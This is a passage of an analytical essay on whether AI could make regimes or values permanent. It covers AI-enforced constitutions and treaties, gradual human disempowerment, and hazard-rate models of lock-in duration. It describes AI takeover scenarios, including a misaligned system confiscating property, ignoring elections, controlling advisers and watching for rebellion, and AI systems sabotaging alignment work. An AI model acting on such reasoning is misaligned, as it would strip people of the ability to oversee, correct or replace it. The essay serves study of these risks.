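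A society that designs its children could lock in its values even without a dictator. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who design children to share their morals could end it without anyone intending to.

Greif and Laitin's theory suggests testing these regimes by how they would affect the conditions that keep them in place. A dictatorship with human staff often has to educate people to run its industry and army, and some of them may use that education to organise against it. A regime run by machines could do without educated citizens. Its subjects would then forget how to govern or fight, which would make revolt less likely. But they would also lose the ability to repair the machinery or notice its faults, so the regime would rely more and more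 on systems that only other systems could check. Better monitoring would help mainly with the slow changes its designers had thought to measure.

The regime would be most vulnerable while it was still replacing its supporters. A general who expects a machine to take his job in five years has less to lose from a coup today, and a ruler can't replace everyone at once. The ruler might get through this period by replacing a small group at a time, starting with those best placed to resist, so that no group large enough to stop him ever had reason to act together. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points to serious technical challenges and resistance from citizens and the rest of the world, and does not consider lock-in of this kind particularly likely.

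### Who may change the instructions

Even a fully automated regime needs a rule about who can change its machines' instructions. If one ruler can, the lock-in depends on what that ruler continues to want. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a similar difficulty in how the United States could persuade its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "type shift" problem, in which a state's aims change as its personnel change and as individual leaders change their minds. Rivals might especially expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. A "power shift" makes this worse, because a penalty that looks heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger.

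A ruler who worried that his aims might change could try to bind himself. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind, or make himself want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire. A simpler method, which doesn't require altering a human brain, is to tell the AI enforcers to ignore any later order to change the constitution. The ruler would then live under machines he couldn't command, even if he had drafted their instructions badly. Many rulers would probably keep the power to amend the constitution for this reason, which would leave a way for the lock-in to end.

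If several people share control, each of them faces the same calculation as the general. AI would make an outsider's revolt almost hopeless, but it would also make a successful palace coup far more valuable, since the winner would command forces that never desert and might live to enjoy that power for thousands of years. In the earlier example, if G rises from 100 to 1,000 while the other values stay the same, an insider gains by plotting once the chance of success exceeds about 1.1%.

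Designers can lower that chance. They might require every faction to approve any change to the machines' instructions, and build the machines to report attempts to evade this rule. Patell and Guest suggest less ambitious measures for the American government: auditing the removal of guarantees from an AI system, limiting access to versions without them, and using a public process to change the system's "model specification", the document that describes how its developer intends it to behave. If such controls were effective, factions could survive indefinitely, each with a veto and unable to get rid of the others. They would still disagree about what the constitution meant and try to influence whoever maintained the machines.

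### Treaties between rivals

Lock-in doesn't require a single ruler of the world. MacAskill argues that one country could lock in its own institutions, which would last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or kept a secure share of world power. Two rival countries could also build an AI system to enforce a treaty between them, and align all their military and police systems with the treaty's terms. Both might prefer this arrangement to war.

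A "treaty bot", a machine that two countries build together to enforce their agreement, would address what political scientists call a commitment problem. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources in that proportion, but the first country could then use its new resources to demand more. Neither country can guarantee that it will keep the agreement, so they may fight even though both would prefer the bargain. A treaty bot could hold the first country to its promise.

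Each side would have to trust a machine that its enemy had helped to design. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote code that looked harmless to expert readers but contained a hidden trick. The task was to write software for nuclear inspectors that would wrongly confirm certain objects as warheads, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program altered how much data it analysed, and could then accept an object with very little fissile material. Modern AI systems may be even harder to check, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers instead of code that a person wrote.

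MacAskill expects progress in interpretability to make verification possible, at least in principle. Patell and Guest point out that inspectors would also have to rule out secret AI systems, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. A single inspection wouldn't be enough, because anyone who holds a system's weights can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. For now, these problems make AI-enforced treaties much less plausible than an AI-enforced domestic constitution, where one government controls all the hardware.

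A treaty that machines could enforce reliably might also be worse than one that can fail, because the weakness of human enforcement has sometimes been the only way out of a terrible agreement. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. Weingast explains in *American Civil War Project* that a "balance rule" between North and South gave the South a veto over national policy. Northerners mostly avoided attacking slavery because any attempt would have harmed them and failed. The compromises of 1820 and 1850 preserved the rule as the country expanded, but a further attempt failed in 1861 and war followed. Machines built to uphold the balance rule would have gone on protecting slavery after the bargain lost its support.

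### One dominant power or many secure ones

Unless a world government or a treaty restrains competition between groups, a group's values may not last even if its machines preserve them perfectly. A society that spends a tenth of its income on temples has less left for factories and weapons than a rival that builds none. Over a long enough period, the rival may absorb the society, or the society may give up its temples to keep pace. Assadi thinks digital minds could speed this up, because owners could easily copy and modify them and would tend to keep the versions that did their jobs best.

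He finds three conditions that could stop this process: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition would inevitably shape the future without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

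Someone who gave each condition an even chance once the earlier ones had failed would have to put the probability at one in eight or more. Assadi doesn't endorse a particular figure. The list also helps in judging lock-in, because the conditions that would let humanity choose its future would also protect a tyrant's choice.

Assadi considers the objection that many practices survive in the modern world even though they put a society at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and relaxing the rules could make those countries more competitive. He replies that technology has been changing too fast for selection to have much effect, since a practice that is a handicap today may not be one in fifty years. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to work. Stagnation is therefore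 dangerous for a regime with active rivals, although it helps a dominant regime preserve its values. Competition could also settle into a stable pattern in which the most competitive practices stay dominant forever, although nobody chose them.

A dominant institution can prevent selection from changing its values by banning practices that would give anyone else an advantage. This works only while it stays dominant, and Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. If a world government broke up into competing states after a million years, most of the Earth's remaining habitable time would be left for selection to change their values. Caplan warns on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to manage global catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours also notes that totalitarian actors could capture bodies created to monitor dangerous technologies.

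The alternative is defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways round them. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islanders had a similar advantage before farming peoples could reach them by sea, and that it let them go on living as hunter-gatherers. MacAskill thinks the distances between stars might favour defenders permanently. If so, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it indefinitely, and the original division of space, whether by a race or an auction, would largely settle how power was distributed afterwards. He estimates that reaching every star system in the Milky Way would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so this division could happen soon after AI transformed industry.

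A world divided into secure territories would be less likely to end up with one set of values than a world under a single government. Some societies might reform themselves, and others could learn from them. But defence-dominance would protect a tyrant from foreign armies just as it would protect better governments. He might still face Caplan's problem of demoralising foreign examples, unless he could block communication or had designed his successors to be unmoved by such examples. For the people in his territory, the lock-in could be as complete as under a world government.

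### Whether a regime needs its critics

A regime with no rivals might still fail through ignorance. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people learn by proposing solutions and letting others find the faults in them. A ruler who punishes critics can't easily tell whether his policies are working, because people stop bringing him bad news. The physicist David Deutsch applies this reasoning to civilisations in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that new problems are inevitable and that nobody can foresee them all, since that would require knowledge that people haven't yet created. In his view, a society that stays the same by suppressing criticism also suppresses the creation of knowledge, so sooner or later a problem it doesn't know how to solve will destroy it.

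Perfect copying does not solve this, because it also preserves the founders' mistakes. More intelligent enforcers do not fully solve it either if nobody is allowed to tell them that the founders were wrong.

One reply is that a dominant institution might meet very few new problems. MacAskill argues that technological maturity would end the upheavals that inventions cause, and that advanced AI would predict and manage most environmental dangers. But new problems would have to be very rare. A regime that met one deadly and unfamiliar problem every thousand years, and had a 99.9% chance of solving each, would still be more likely than not to fall within a million years.

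The regime would also have to reach technological maturity first, which would take a lot of research and therefore a lot of criticism. If it froze its technology early instead, it would have fewer inventions to deal with but would know less when something unexpected happened.

Another reply is that the regime could allow criticism of means but not of ends. Its AI scientists could argue freely about how to deflect an asteroid or cure a disease, provided that none of them questioned the constitution. This would work for many problems, but the two kinds of criticism can't always be separated. Suppose the constitution forbids genetic engineering and a new disease threatens every food crop. A scientist who reports that only genetic engineering can save the harvest is talking about means, but is also arguing against the constitution. The regime then has to make an exception or face famine. An institution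 that ranked its own survival above its other rules would make the exception, and after enough exceptions its constitution might look quite different.

It is also unclear whether a mind creative enough to solve an entirely new problem could be kept from questioning the purpose of solving it. Popper and Deutsch reasoned from human societies, where the people who criticise policies are often the people who want a different government. AI systems might be able to criticise policies without wanting a different government, but nobody yet knows whether this would hold for very capable systems over long periods. Popper and Deutsch's argument is strong against a regime that forbids all inquiry, but weaker against one that protects only a few broad aims and lets its scientists criticise everything else.

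Even if the argument is right, it gives little reason to hope for escape. A problem the regime could not solve might destroy it and free its subjects, but a plague or a failed food supply could just as easily kill them all.

### Keeping a way out

Founders who were unsure of their own values could give the regime a way to end. The simplest is an expiry date, after which the enforcers would stop upholding the constitution or would hand their powers to an elected body. An expiry date is a problem for a government that depends on people, because officials who expect to lose their jobs next year have less reason to obey this year. AI enforcers could work normally until the last day, so expiry dates may be more practical for a regime that relies on them.

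A ruler whose power is due to expire in ten years could spend that time arranging to keep it for another twenty. Patell and Guest find a similar weakness in a scheme where the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked a rival. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until it had them and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using an asset that can stay in foreign hands indefinitely, such as AI chips housed abroad that the United States could use remotely but the hosts could seize or destroy. The same arrangement might help to enforce an expiry date, if the people holding the chips were strong enough to keep control of them and wanted the regime to end.

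Reserving the power to amend the constitution, for example by the popular vote that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, avoids having to choose a date. Designed populations threaten this arrangement. If a government or a few companies choose the preferences of most new citizens, they also choose the results of future elections, and honest elections could continue indefinitely without changing anything. The constitution would therefore have to restrict who may create voters and what preferences those creators may give them.

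Voting also has to be safe for the losers. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises Weingast's view that citizens who fear for their property and well-being will often support action outside the constitution. If a single vote could change everything, including the right to hold another vote, each faction would have a strong reason to win once and then abolish voting. Voting is more likely to remain a way out if the majority cannot change certain rights or the voting procedure itself, although this restriction is also a lock-in, of a much narrower kind.

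Founders could instead tell the enforcers to accept any change the founders would endorse after careful reflection. This would allow the correction of mistakes the founders would regret, but somebody has to decide what counts as careful reflection. If the enforcers decide, their biases could determine the result, and if the ruler decides, this instruction adds little to an ordinary power to amend the rules.

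Any of these exits would also have to survive the replacement of the AI systems that guard it. Patell and Guest consider a chain of AI systems in which each helps to build its successor only if the successor will carry the same guarantee. Their example is a promise never to help the United States destroy another country, but the guarantee could also be an expiry date or a right to vote. A small chance of failure at each step would add up. If a guarantee had a 99% chance of passing from each generation to the next, it would be more likely than not to have failed after 69 generations. At 99.9%, that would take 693 generations.

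Patell and Guest think the technique would be extremely hard to develop, since developers can't yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation of AI systems. It could also be dangerous, because it would deliberately suppress the ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers regard as essential for preventing accidents. Someone could also use it to pass on malicious principles. A temporary guarantee might be enough for Patell and Guest's purpose, because America's rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up. A guarantee meant to protect future generations' right to change their government would have to last much longer.

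The people who could insist on a way out may also lose their influence early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that agreements to share power after AGI arrives are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to accelerate its own development. They recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. As long as several groups each hold something the others need, any of them can refuse to cooperate with a constitution that has no way out.

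## Whether a disempowered humanity could regain influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose this power to refuse without anyone setting out to take it from them. They assume that AI systems mostly follow instructions and that none tries to seize power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions needed human labour and thought to run. AI would end that need, and votes and purchases might then count for less too.

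A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and their wages give other firms a reason to make what workers want. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what they want. Managers may also lose money by overruling AI systems. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a corporate board that goes against its AI systems' advice and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. Other boards would then learn not to overrule their own systems.

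Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. A government that taxes AI companies and runs its army and ministries with machines could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Officials who still wanted to help might not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

Culture has also depended on people, because groups that adopted ideas harmful to their own members became less productive and tended to lose out to other groups. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that mostly criticises the argument, accepts this point. Once machines do the productive work, a group could adopt a doctrine hostile to human life without falling behind.

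Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist. People without wages have less money for parties, unions and newspapers. A government that depends on revenue from AI companies is unlikely to restrain them, and a public that sees human judgment as a source of delay may not ask it to. But the same links could also protect people. Voters who still control the government can tax the machines, and people with money can pay for culture that suits them. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to expect losses to spread faster than recoveries.

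### Where permanence enters the argument

Kulveit and colleagues mostly explain how people would lose influence. They address permanence only at the end, where they infer that people who have lost influence over all three systems would also lack the means to regain it.

Bargaining theory helps to test this inference. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats humans and AI systems as two parties dividing the gains from cooperation. Humans have leverage because they supply resources, such as labour and chips, and because they can impose costs. In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If T is the total they can produce together, and d_H and d_A are what humans and AI systems would get alone, then humans receive

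d_H + ½(T − d_H − d_A).

Suppose T is 100, and without a deal the AI systems would get 60 and humans 10. Under a deal, humans receive 25. If the AI systems improve until they could get 99 alone, and humans become so dependent that they could get only 1, humans receive 1. But if humans could also do 20 units of damage by refusing a deal, at no cost to themselves, the AI systems would get only 79 without one, and humans would receive 11.

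This explains why people might end up with very little, but it gives no reason to think that their share would stay small, since the division changes whenever either side's alternatives change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates these two claims by counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a loss of control that eventually ends.

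*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models automation inside firms. It proves that once an AI agent costs less than a person, after allowing for risk, a firm that minimises costs never goes back to that person. But the proof holds human costs and the organisation's rules fixed, and assumes that switching is nearly free. New regulation, better-trained workers or a rise in the risks of using AI could each reverse the result.

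Losing bargaining power would disempower humanity permanently only if nothing later restored that power and people had no way to influence the AI systems in charge except by bargaining. A system built to obey people would obey them even if they had nothing to offer it.

### Property, votes and advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that people would become economically powerless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because AI workers are easy to copy, and governments could tax anything above that cost at more than 50%. It also argues that there is no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything, because a person can compete just as well by letting an AI system manage their money without supervision.

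Ownership gives people influence only if courts and police enforce property rights, and AI would probably run those institutions too. Today, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but people who lived entirely on capital would have nothing to fall back on if they lost it. Most people also own little capital, so ownership would mainly preserve the influence of a few.

Humans' share of wealth can shrink even when their property rights are well enforced. Suppose that humans own 99% of all capital and AI-controlled organisations own 1%, that both earn the same return, and that humans spend 2% of their capital each year while the organisations reinvest everything. The organisations' holdings would equal humanity's after about 230 years. A tax on the organisations' wealth could prevent this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of company for AI agents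 called the A-corp, responds to the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that governments can tax and redistribute A-corps' assets, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Much then depends on whether voting still gives people influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state will have little reason to represent its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that taxes matter so much, and attributes ordinary people's influence to what they can do if ignored, including striking, rebelling and voting. The objection is fair but offers little comfort, because automation would also weaken strikes and rebellions.

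Voting could still be effective after automation if the AI systems that run the government treat election results as binding. People could then regain control by voting for it, even after centuries of neglect. But they would have to know what to ask for, and the systems would have to follow the voters when their wishes conflicted with the government's aims. Legal authority can also long outlast real power. The British monarch may still legally refuse assent to a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and one who did so now would probably lose the power altogether.

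Honest AI advisers could help people notice that they were losing influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside if truthful advisers were warning them. They would be few enough to negotiate and would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The paper estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This estimate is a guess, but the argument behind it is strong where a few people do control the institutions. If they kept that control, the result would be rule by a human elite, and everyone else would still need a way to regain influence.

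*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that corporations and states would have AI representatives too. It imagines that humans have 60% of all agency, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI makes all three ten times as effective, their shares stay the same. If it makes humans twice as effective and corporations and states ten times as effective, the human share falls to about 23%. AI representatives would therefore restore human influence only if people had better ones than corporations and states did, or used them to take control of those institutions.

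People might not want honest advisers either. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this possibility while trying to build the strongest version of the argument it criticises. In that version, AI companies sell products that flatter their users, the users come to prefer systems that play down the danger, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. The notes still suggest that such half-aligned AI would probably not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment much faster than people can. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would improve their successors. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which would turn a gradual loss of power into an ordinary takeover.

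### Revolt, rivalry and breakdown

Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would watch their own displacement and do nothing. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the rural labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent union action against AI in the creative industries. He thinks displaced professionals may organise better than earlier workers could.

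Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the machines stayed. Revolt is also most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people. It could prevent disempowerment or interrupt it early, but it is much less likely to end it once machines have replaced police and soldiers, which is when Kulveit and colleagues expect revolutions to fail.

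He also argues that disempowerment would not happen the same way in every country. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more heavily than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy AI. People might therefore stay in charge in one region after losing control in another, and could later help the other region recover. To do so, the human-run region would have to withstand the competitive pressure that Assadi describes, which would be severe if handing decisions to AI made a country much richer and stronger.

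Rivalry between AI-run institutions might also give people bargaining power. If two blocs were almost equally strong, even a small human contribution could decide the contest, and each bloc might offer people rights in return for their support. European governments sometimes made such offers when they needed mass armies. An AI-run bloc would do the same only if gaining human support took fewer resources than building more machines, and people would keep those rights only if the bloc kept its promises after the contest ended.

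If AI systems broke down, human labour could become valuable again. A solar storm, a software fault or a collapse in chip production might disable the systems for years. The breakdown would have to harm people less than it damaged the machines, which might not happen if people relied on machines to grow their food. Enough people would also need to know how to farm, repair equipment and govern, and they would need time to establish themselves before the machines recovered. Even if they succeeded, they might face the same competitive pressures that led their ancestors to hand over control.

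The AI systems in charge might also decide to give power back. A single dominant system could do this at any time. Where many AI-run institutions compete, one that returned power to people might be outcompeted before this made much difference. A random change in an AI system's goals wouldn't help much, since few of its possible new goals would involve putting people in charge.

### A threshold in institutional capacity

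All the routes that depend on human action require people who are still able to govern. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* models how this ability might disappear. It defines capacity, C, as an institution's ability to challenge and change AI recommendations. Each year,

C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α if the capacity goes unused).

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes its capacity, and α is the rate of further loss from disuse. Delegation rises as public attention shifts to emotionally intense issues and as capacity falls. In the baseline case, δ is 8% and α is 9%, so an institution that delegates every decision and never uses its own judgment loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year.

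Sahoo reports that capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years if erosion is slower and 8 to 12 if it is faster. Formal procedures for contesting AI decisions delay the drop below that point from about 18 years to about 25. Every case ends the same way, which Sahoo presents as evidence that the result is robust.

The equation guarantees that result because it multiplies capacity, C, by a number that is never greater than one, so capacity can never grow, however much an institution spends on training. Even an institution that delegated only a tenth of its decisions and kept its staff in practice would lose half its capacity in about 86 years. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full redesign of government, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

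The model would allow recovery if it let people learn. If training restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, an institution losing 17% a year would settle at about 23% of full capacity instead of falling towards zero, and its capacity would rise again if it stopped delegating. The point of no return is a separate assumption Sahoo makes about institutions' incentives, not a result of the equation.

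The historical evidence for this assumption is thin. Sahoo finds that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not return to its earlier level when the economy recovered from the financial crisis. This fits the model, but the government may have been able to restore the budget and chosen not to. The paper also gives prevention's share of all federal spending in 2007 as 86%, which cannot be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Sahoo concedes that the model can't represent revolutions or sudden regime changes, which are among the likelier ways for people to recover power.

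The model is more useful as a warning that legal authority does little for people who have forgotten how to exercise it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) makes a similar point about individual users. It proposes a "recovery mechanism" that lets a user stop the AI's advice, provides a quiet period to regain concentration, and then returns the decision and the responsibility for it to the user. A person might need an hour of quiet, but a government that had relied on AI for fifty years would have to train a generation of officials. Sahoo's own proposals aim to prevent this by protecting the budgets of long-term planning bodies and reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even when this is slower.

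### After a takeover

In a sudden takeover, an AI system would deliberately close many of these routes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three mechanisms of disempowerment from Bales (2024): AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could involve only the last two. A misaligned system that had seized control would have reason to use all three, because people who regained influence might switch it off or change its goals.

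An AI system that had taken over could confiscate property, ignore elections, control what any AI adviser told people, store backups against a breakdown and watch for rebellion. If it killed everyone, recovery would be impossible. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people might not recognise the danger of a takeover until it was too late to respond, while a gradual loss of influence would give them years to study the problem and correct it. However, 80,000 Hours notes that the first people to hand decisions to AI would see good results, and the signs of trouble might come much later. Even so, people would have more time and more allies than after a takeover.

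An AI takeover might not produce a stable government. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects an AI civilisation to continue growing after humanity has lost control. The system that founded it might not know how to build successors that shared its goals, since it would have gained power because humans failed to solve the same problem. Its copies might develop different aims and fight, or a newer system might replace it.

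None of this would necessarily return power to people. When British rule ended in the thirteen American colonies, power passed to the colonists and not to the Native nations whose land they occupied. When one AI system overthrows another, power will probably go to whoever has the most computing power, energy and weapons. A humanity that has lost all three is unlikely to gain it.

Suppose each AI regime lasts 100 years on average, and humans have a one-in-1,000 chance of regaining control whenever one falls. Most regimes would be short by historical standards, but people would remain disempowered for about 100,000 years on average. If the chance stayed the same, they would eventually recover. But the chance would be more likely to shrink as people lost skills and territory and AI systems depended on them less.

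If humanity had a 10% chance of recovering influence when the first regime collapsed, and that chance halved with each later collapse, the total chance of ever recovering would be only about 19%, however many regimes rose and fell. There would be an 81% chance that disempowerment was strictly permanent, even though no regime lasted forever. Almost nine-tenths of the chance of recovery would come from the first three collapses, while people still had some of what they needed to govern.

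## What models of duration and published estimates say

In that last example, most of the chance of recovery came early because the odds of escape halved with each collapse. Any lock-in raises the same issue, since how long it lasts depends on how its chance of ending changes as it ages. If h(t) is the hazard rate t years after the lock-in began, the probability that it is still in place after T years is

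S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

S(T) is the survival probability, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The integral adds up the hazard from year 0 to year T. A total of 0.69 gives the lock-in an even chance of having ended, and a total of 5 puts its chance of survival below 1%.

A constant hazard h adds up to hT over a time T. This total grows without limit, so the lock-in eventually ends with probability 1. A lock-in has some chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls fast enough that the total over all future time is finite.

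Suppose that two regimes each start with a 1% annual hazard of ending. In the first, the hazard after t years is proportional to 100/(100 + t), so it falls to half its initial level after a century and a tenth after 900 years. This regime's probability of surviving T years is 100/(100 + T), which is 9% for 1,000 years and 0.01% for a million. The probability approaches zero as T grows, so the regime is certain to end eventually. In the second regime, the hazard shrinks with the square of the same fraction. Its total hazard over all time is exactly 1, which gives it a 37% chance of never ending. The first regime has a 50% chance of surviving its first century and the second has a 61% chance, so a hundred years of history would barely help distinguish them.

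Hazards from separate causes also add together, so a regime can remove most of them and still be far from permanent. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists six things that have kept past societies changing. Technology might remove five of them: ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, rulers' limited ability to monitor and control events, natural shocks, and governments' wish to keep improving things. The sixth is competition between societies, which he thinks technology is less likely to end. If each cause added a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of the regime ending, the regime would last 167 years on average. Removing the first five would raise that average to 1,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give an example of this effect, citing an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator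 in power for only four more years.

Karnofsky does see ways competition might stop. If AI automated research, whoever developed it a few months before others could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries, and might then face no serious rival.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent in stages after taking power. MacAskill describes a world government that can very probably hold on for 10 years, uses those years to make itself secure for 20 more, and uses those 20 to secure another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone had the technology for a permanent regime, and he thinks it may already be possible to reach that point.

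MacAskill gives no failure rates for this scenario, but the result depends on them. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 37 periods are enough to pass a trillion years. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in each period would have a 0.99³⁷, or about 69%, chance of lasting that long. Its chance of lasting forever would be zero, because the same risk recurs in every period without end. But its chance of survival would not drop below one half until the 69th period, about six billion trillion years after the founding, when the last stars should long since have burned out. Such a regime would not be strictly permanent, but the difference would not matter in practice to anyone living under it.

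If the chance of failure is 10% in every period, the regime is more likely than not to fall by the end of its seventh period, 1,270 years in, and has only a 2% chance of lasting a trillion years. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves each period, the regime has about a 98% chance of never ending, and nearly all of its risk falls in the first few decades.

The long durations in these examples come mostly from the doubling. A regime that could only secure another 10 years at a time, with the same 1% risk, would have about a 50% chance of falling within 690 years. To keep the risk at 1% while the periods double, the regime has to halve its yearly hazard each time. By the 37th period, which would last nearly 700 billion years, the hazard would have to be about 1 in 70 trillion a year.

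The regime may be unable to reduce some hazards. If hostile aliens, or physical events that nobody yet understands, added a fixed one-in-a-billion chance each year of ending the regime, it would last no more than about a billion years on average, however often it doubled its own security. That would be effectively permanent for a civilisation confined to the Earth, but not for one that could spread to the stars. The doubling argument therefore supports lock-in lasting millions of years much more strongly than lock-in lasting forever.

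It also needs a regime that wants to start and is able to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the early steps could be easy because a dominant group would not have to achieve full stability at once, or even decide what it wanted to preserve. It might begin by preventing wars and coups and settle its values over the following centuries, so that lock-in would not happen at any single moment. They also think AI could speed up social and technological change so much that people would need unusually stable institutions just to stay safe and keep their influence for an ordinary lifetime. Once a government had set up central enforcement and constant vetting of AI systems, further stability might take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that the surveillance a government uses to secure its power could also reduce the danger from new weapons, which would give the government another reason to introduce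 surveillance. None of this guarantees that security would double on schedule, since each further improvement could just as well take more effort than the last.

### When nobody knows the hazard

These examples assume a known hazard, but nobody knows the hazard for an AI-enforced regime. Suppose someone is 90% confident that such a regime would have a constant hazard of 1 in 200 a year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI would make the hazard negligible. The chance that the regime lasts 1,000 years is then 0.9 × e⁻⁵ + 0.1, or about 11%. Only 0.6 percentage points of this come from the 1-in-200 case, and the rest comes from the possibility of a negligible hazard. Averaging the two hazards first would give 0.45% a year and a survival chance of about 1%, which is too low by about a factor of ten.

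Over a million years, the chance of survival is still 10%. This equals the credence that the hazard is negligible, because the larger hazard, whether 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, would have ended the regime long before then. Lowering that credence to 1% would lower the million-year estimate to 1% too. Evidence about how quickly ordinary regimes fall matters only to the extent that it changes that credence.

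If the regime in the example reached its thousandth year, an observer should raise their confidence that its hazard was negligible from 10% to about 94%. Their estimate of the yearly hazard would fall from 0.45% to about 0.03%, even though the regime's actual hazard had not fallen.

However, the hazard has to stay negligible for the regime to last. A regime that was almost perfectly safe for 10,000 years and then returned to a hazard of 1 in 200 would be very unlikely to last 12,000 years. The 10% in the example should therefore cover only futures in which the hazard never rises again, and claiming that it never will is stronger than claiming that AI would make a regime very secure.

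### How long it matters that a lock-in was prevented

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), uses the same mathematics to ask how long a deliberate change to the world keeps making a difference. His model includes "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the change took place. If someone prevents human extinction, for example, a later catastrophe that killed everyone would nullify the achievement. So would the rise of a new civilisation that would have replaced humanity if it had died out. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

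Tarsney's main example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would, on his deliberately pessimistic figures, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity stays on the Earth and goes on producing 6 billion years of healthy life annually, the expected gain from the second option is roughly

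(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) / r = 0.00012 / r

years of healthy life. This beats public health only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, or roughly 1 in 80 million. If humanity instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and r need only be below 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400.

These thresholds depend on Tarsney's other figures. If $1 million bought a one-in-10-billion reduction in risk, and the total value of life in the solar system rose to 100 times today's level, the threshold without space settlement would rise to 0.006 a year. But r is the least certain quantity. Tarsney is reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 100 a year and sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 1 in 100 billion billion. He finds that this uncertainty strengthens the case for working on the far future, because the smallest values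 of r contribute so much to the expected value. The case then rests on small probabilities of enormous outcomes, which many people distrust as a guide to action.

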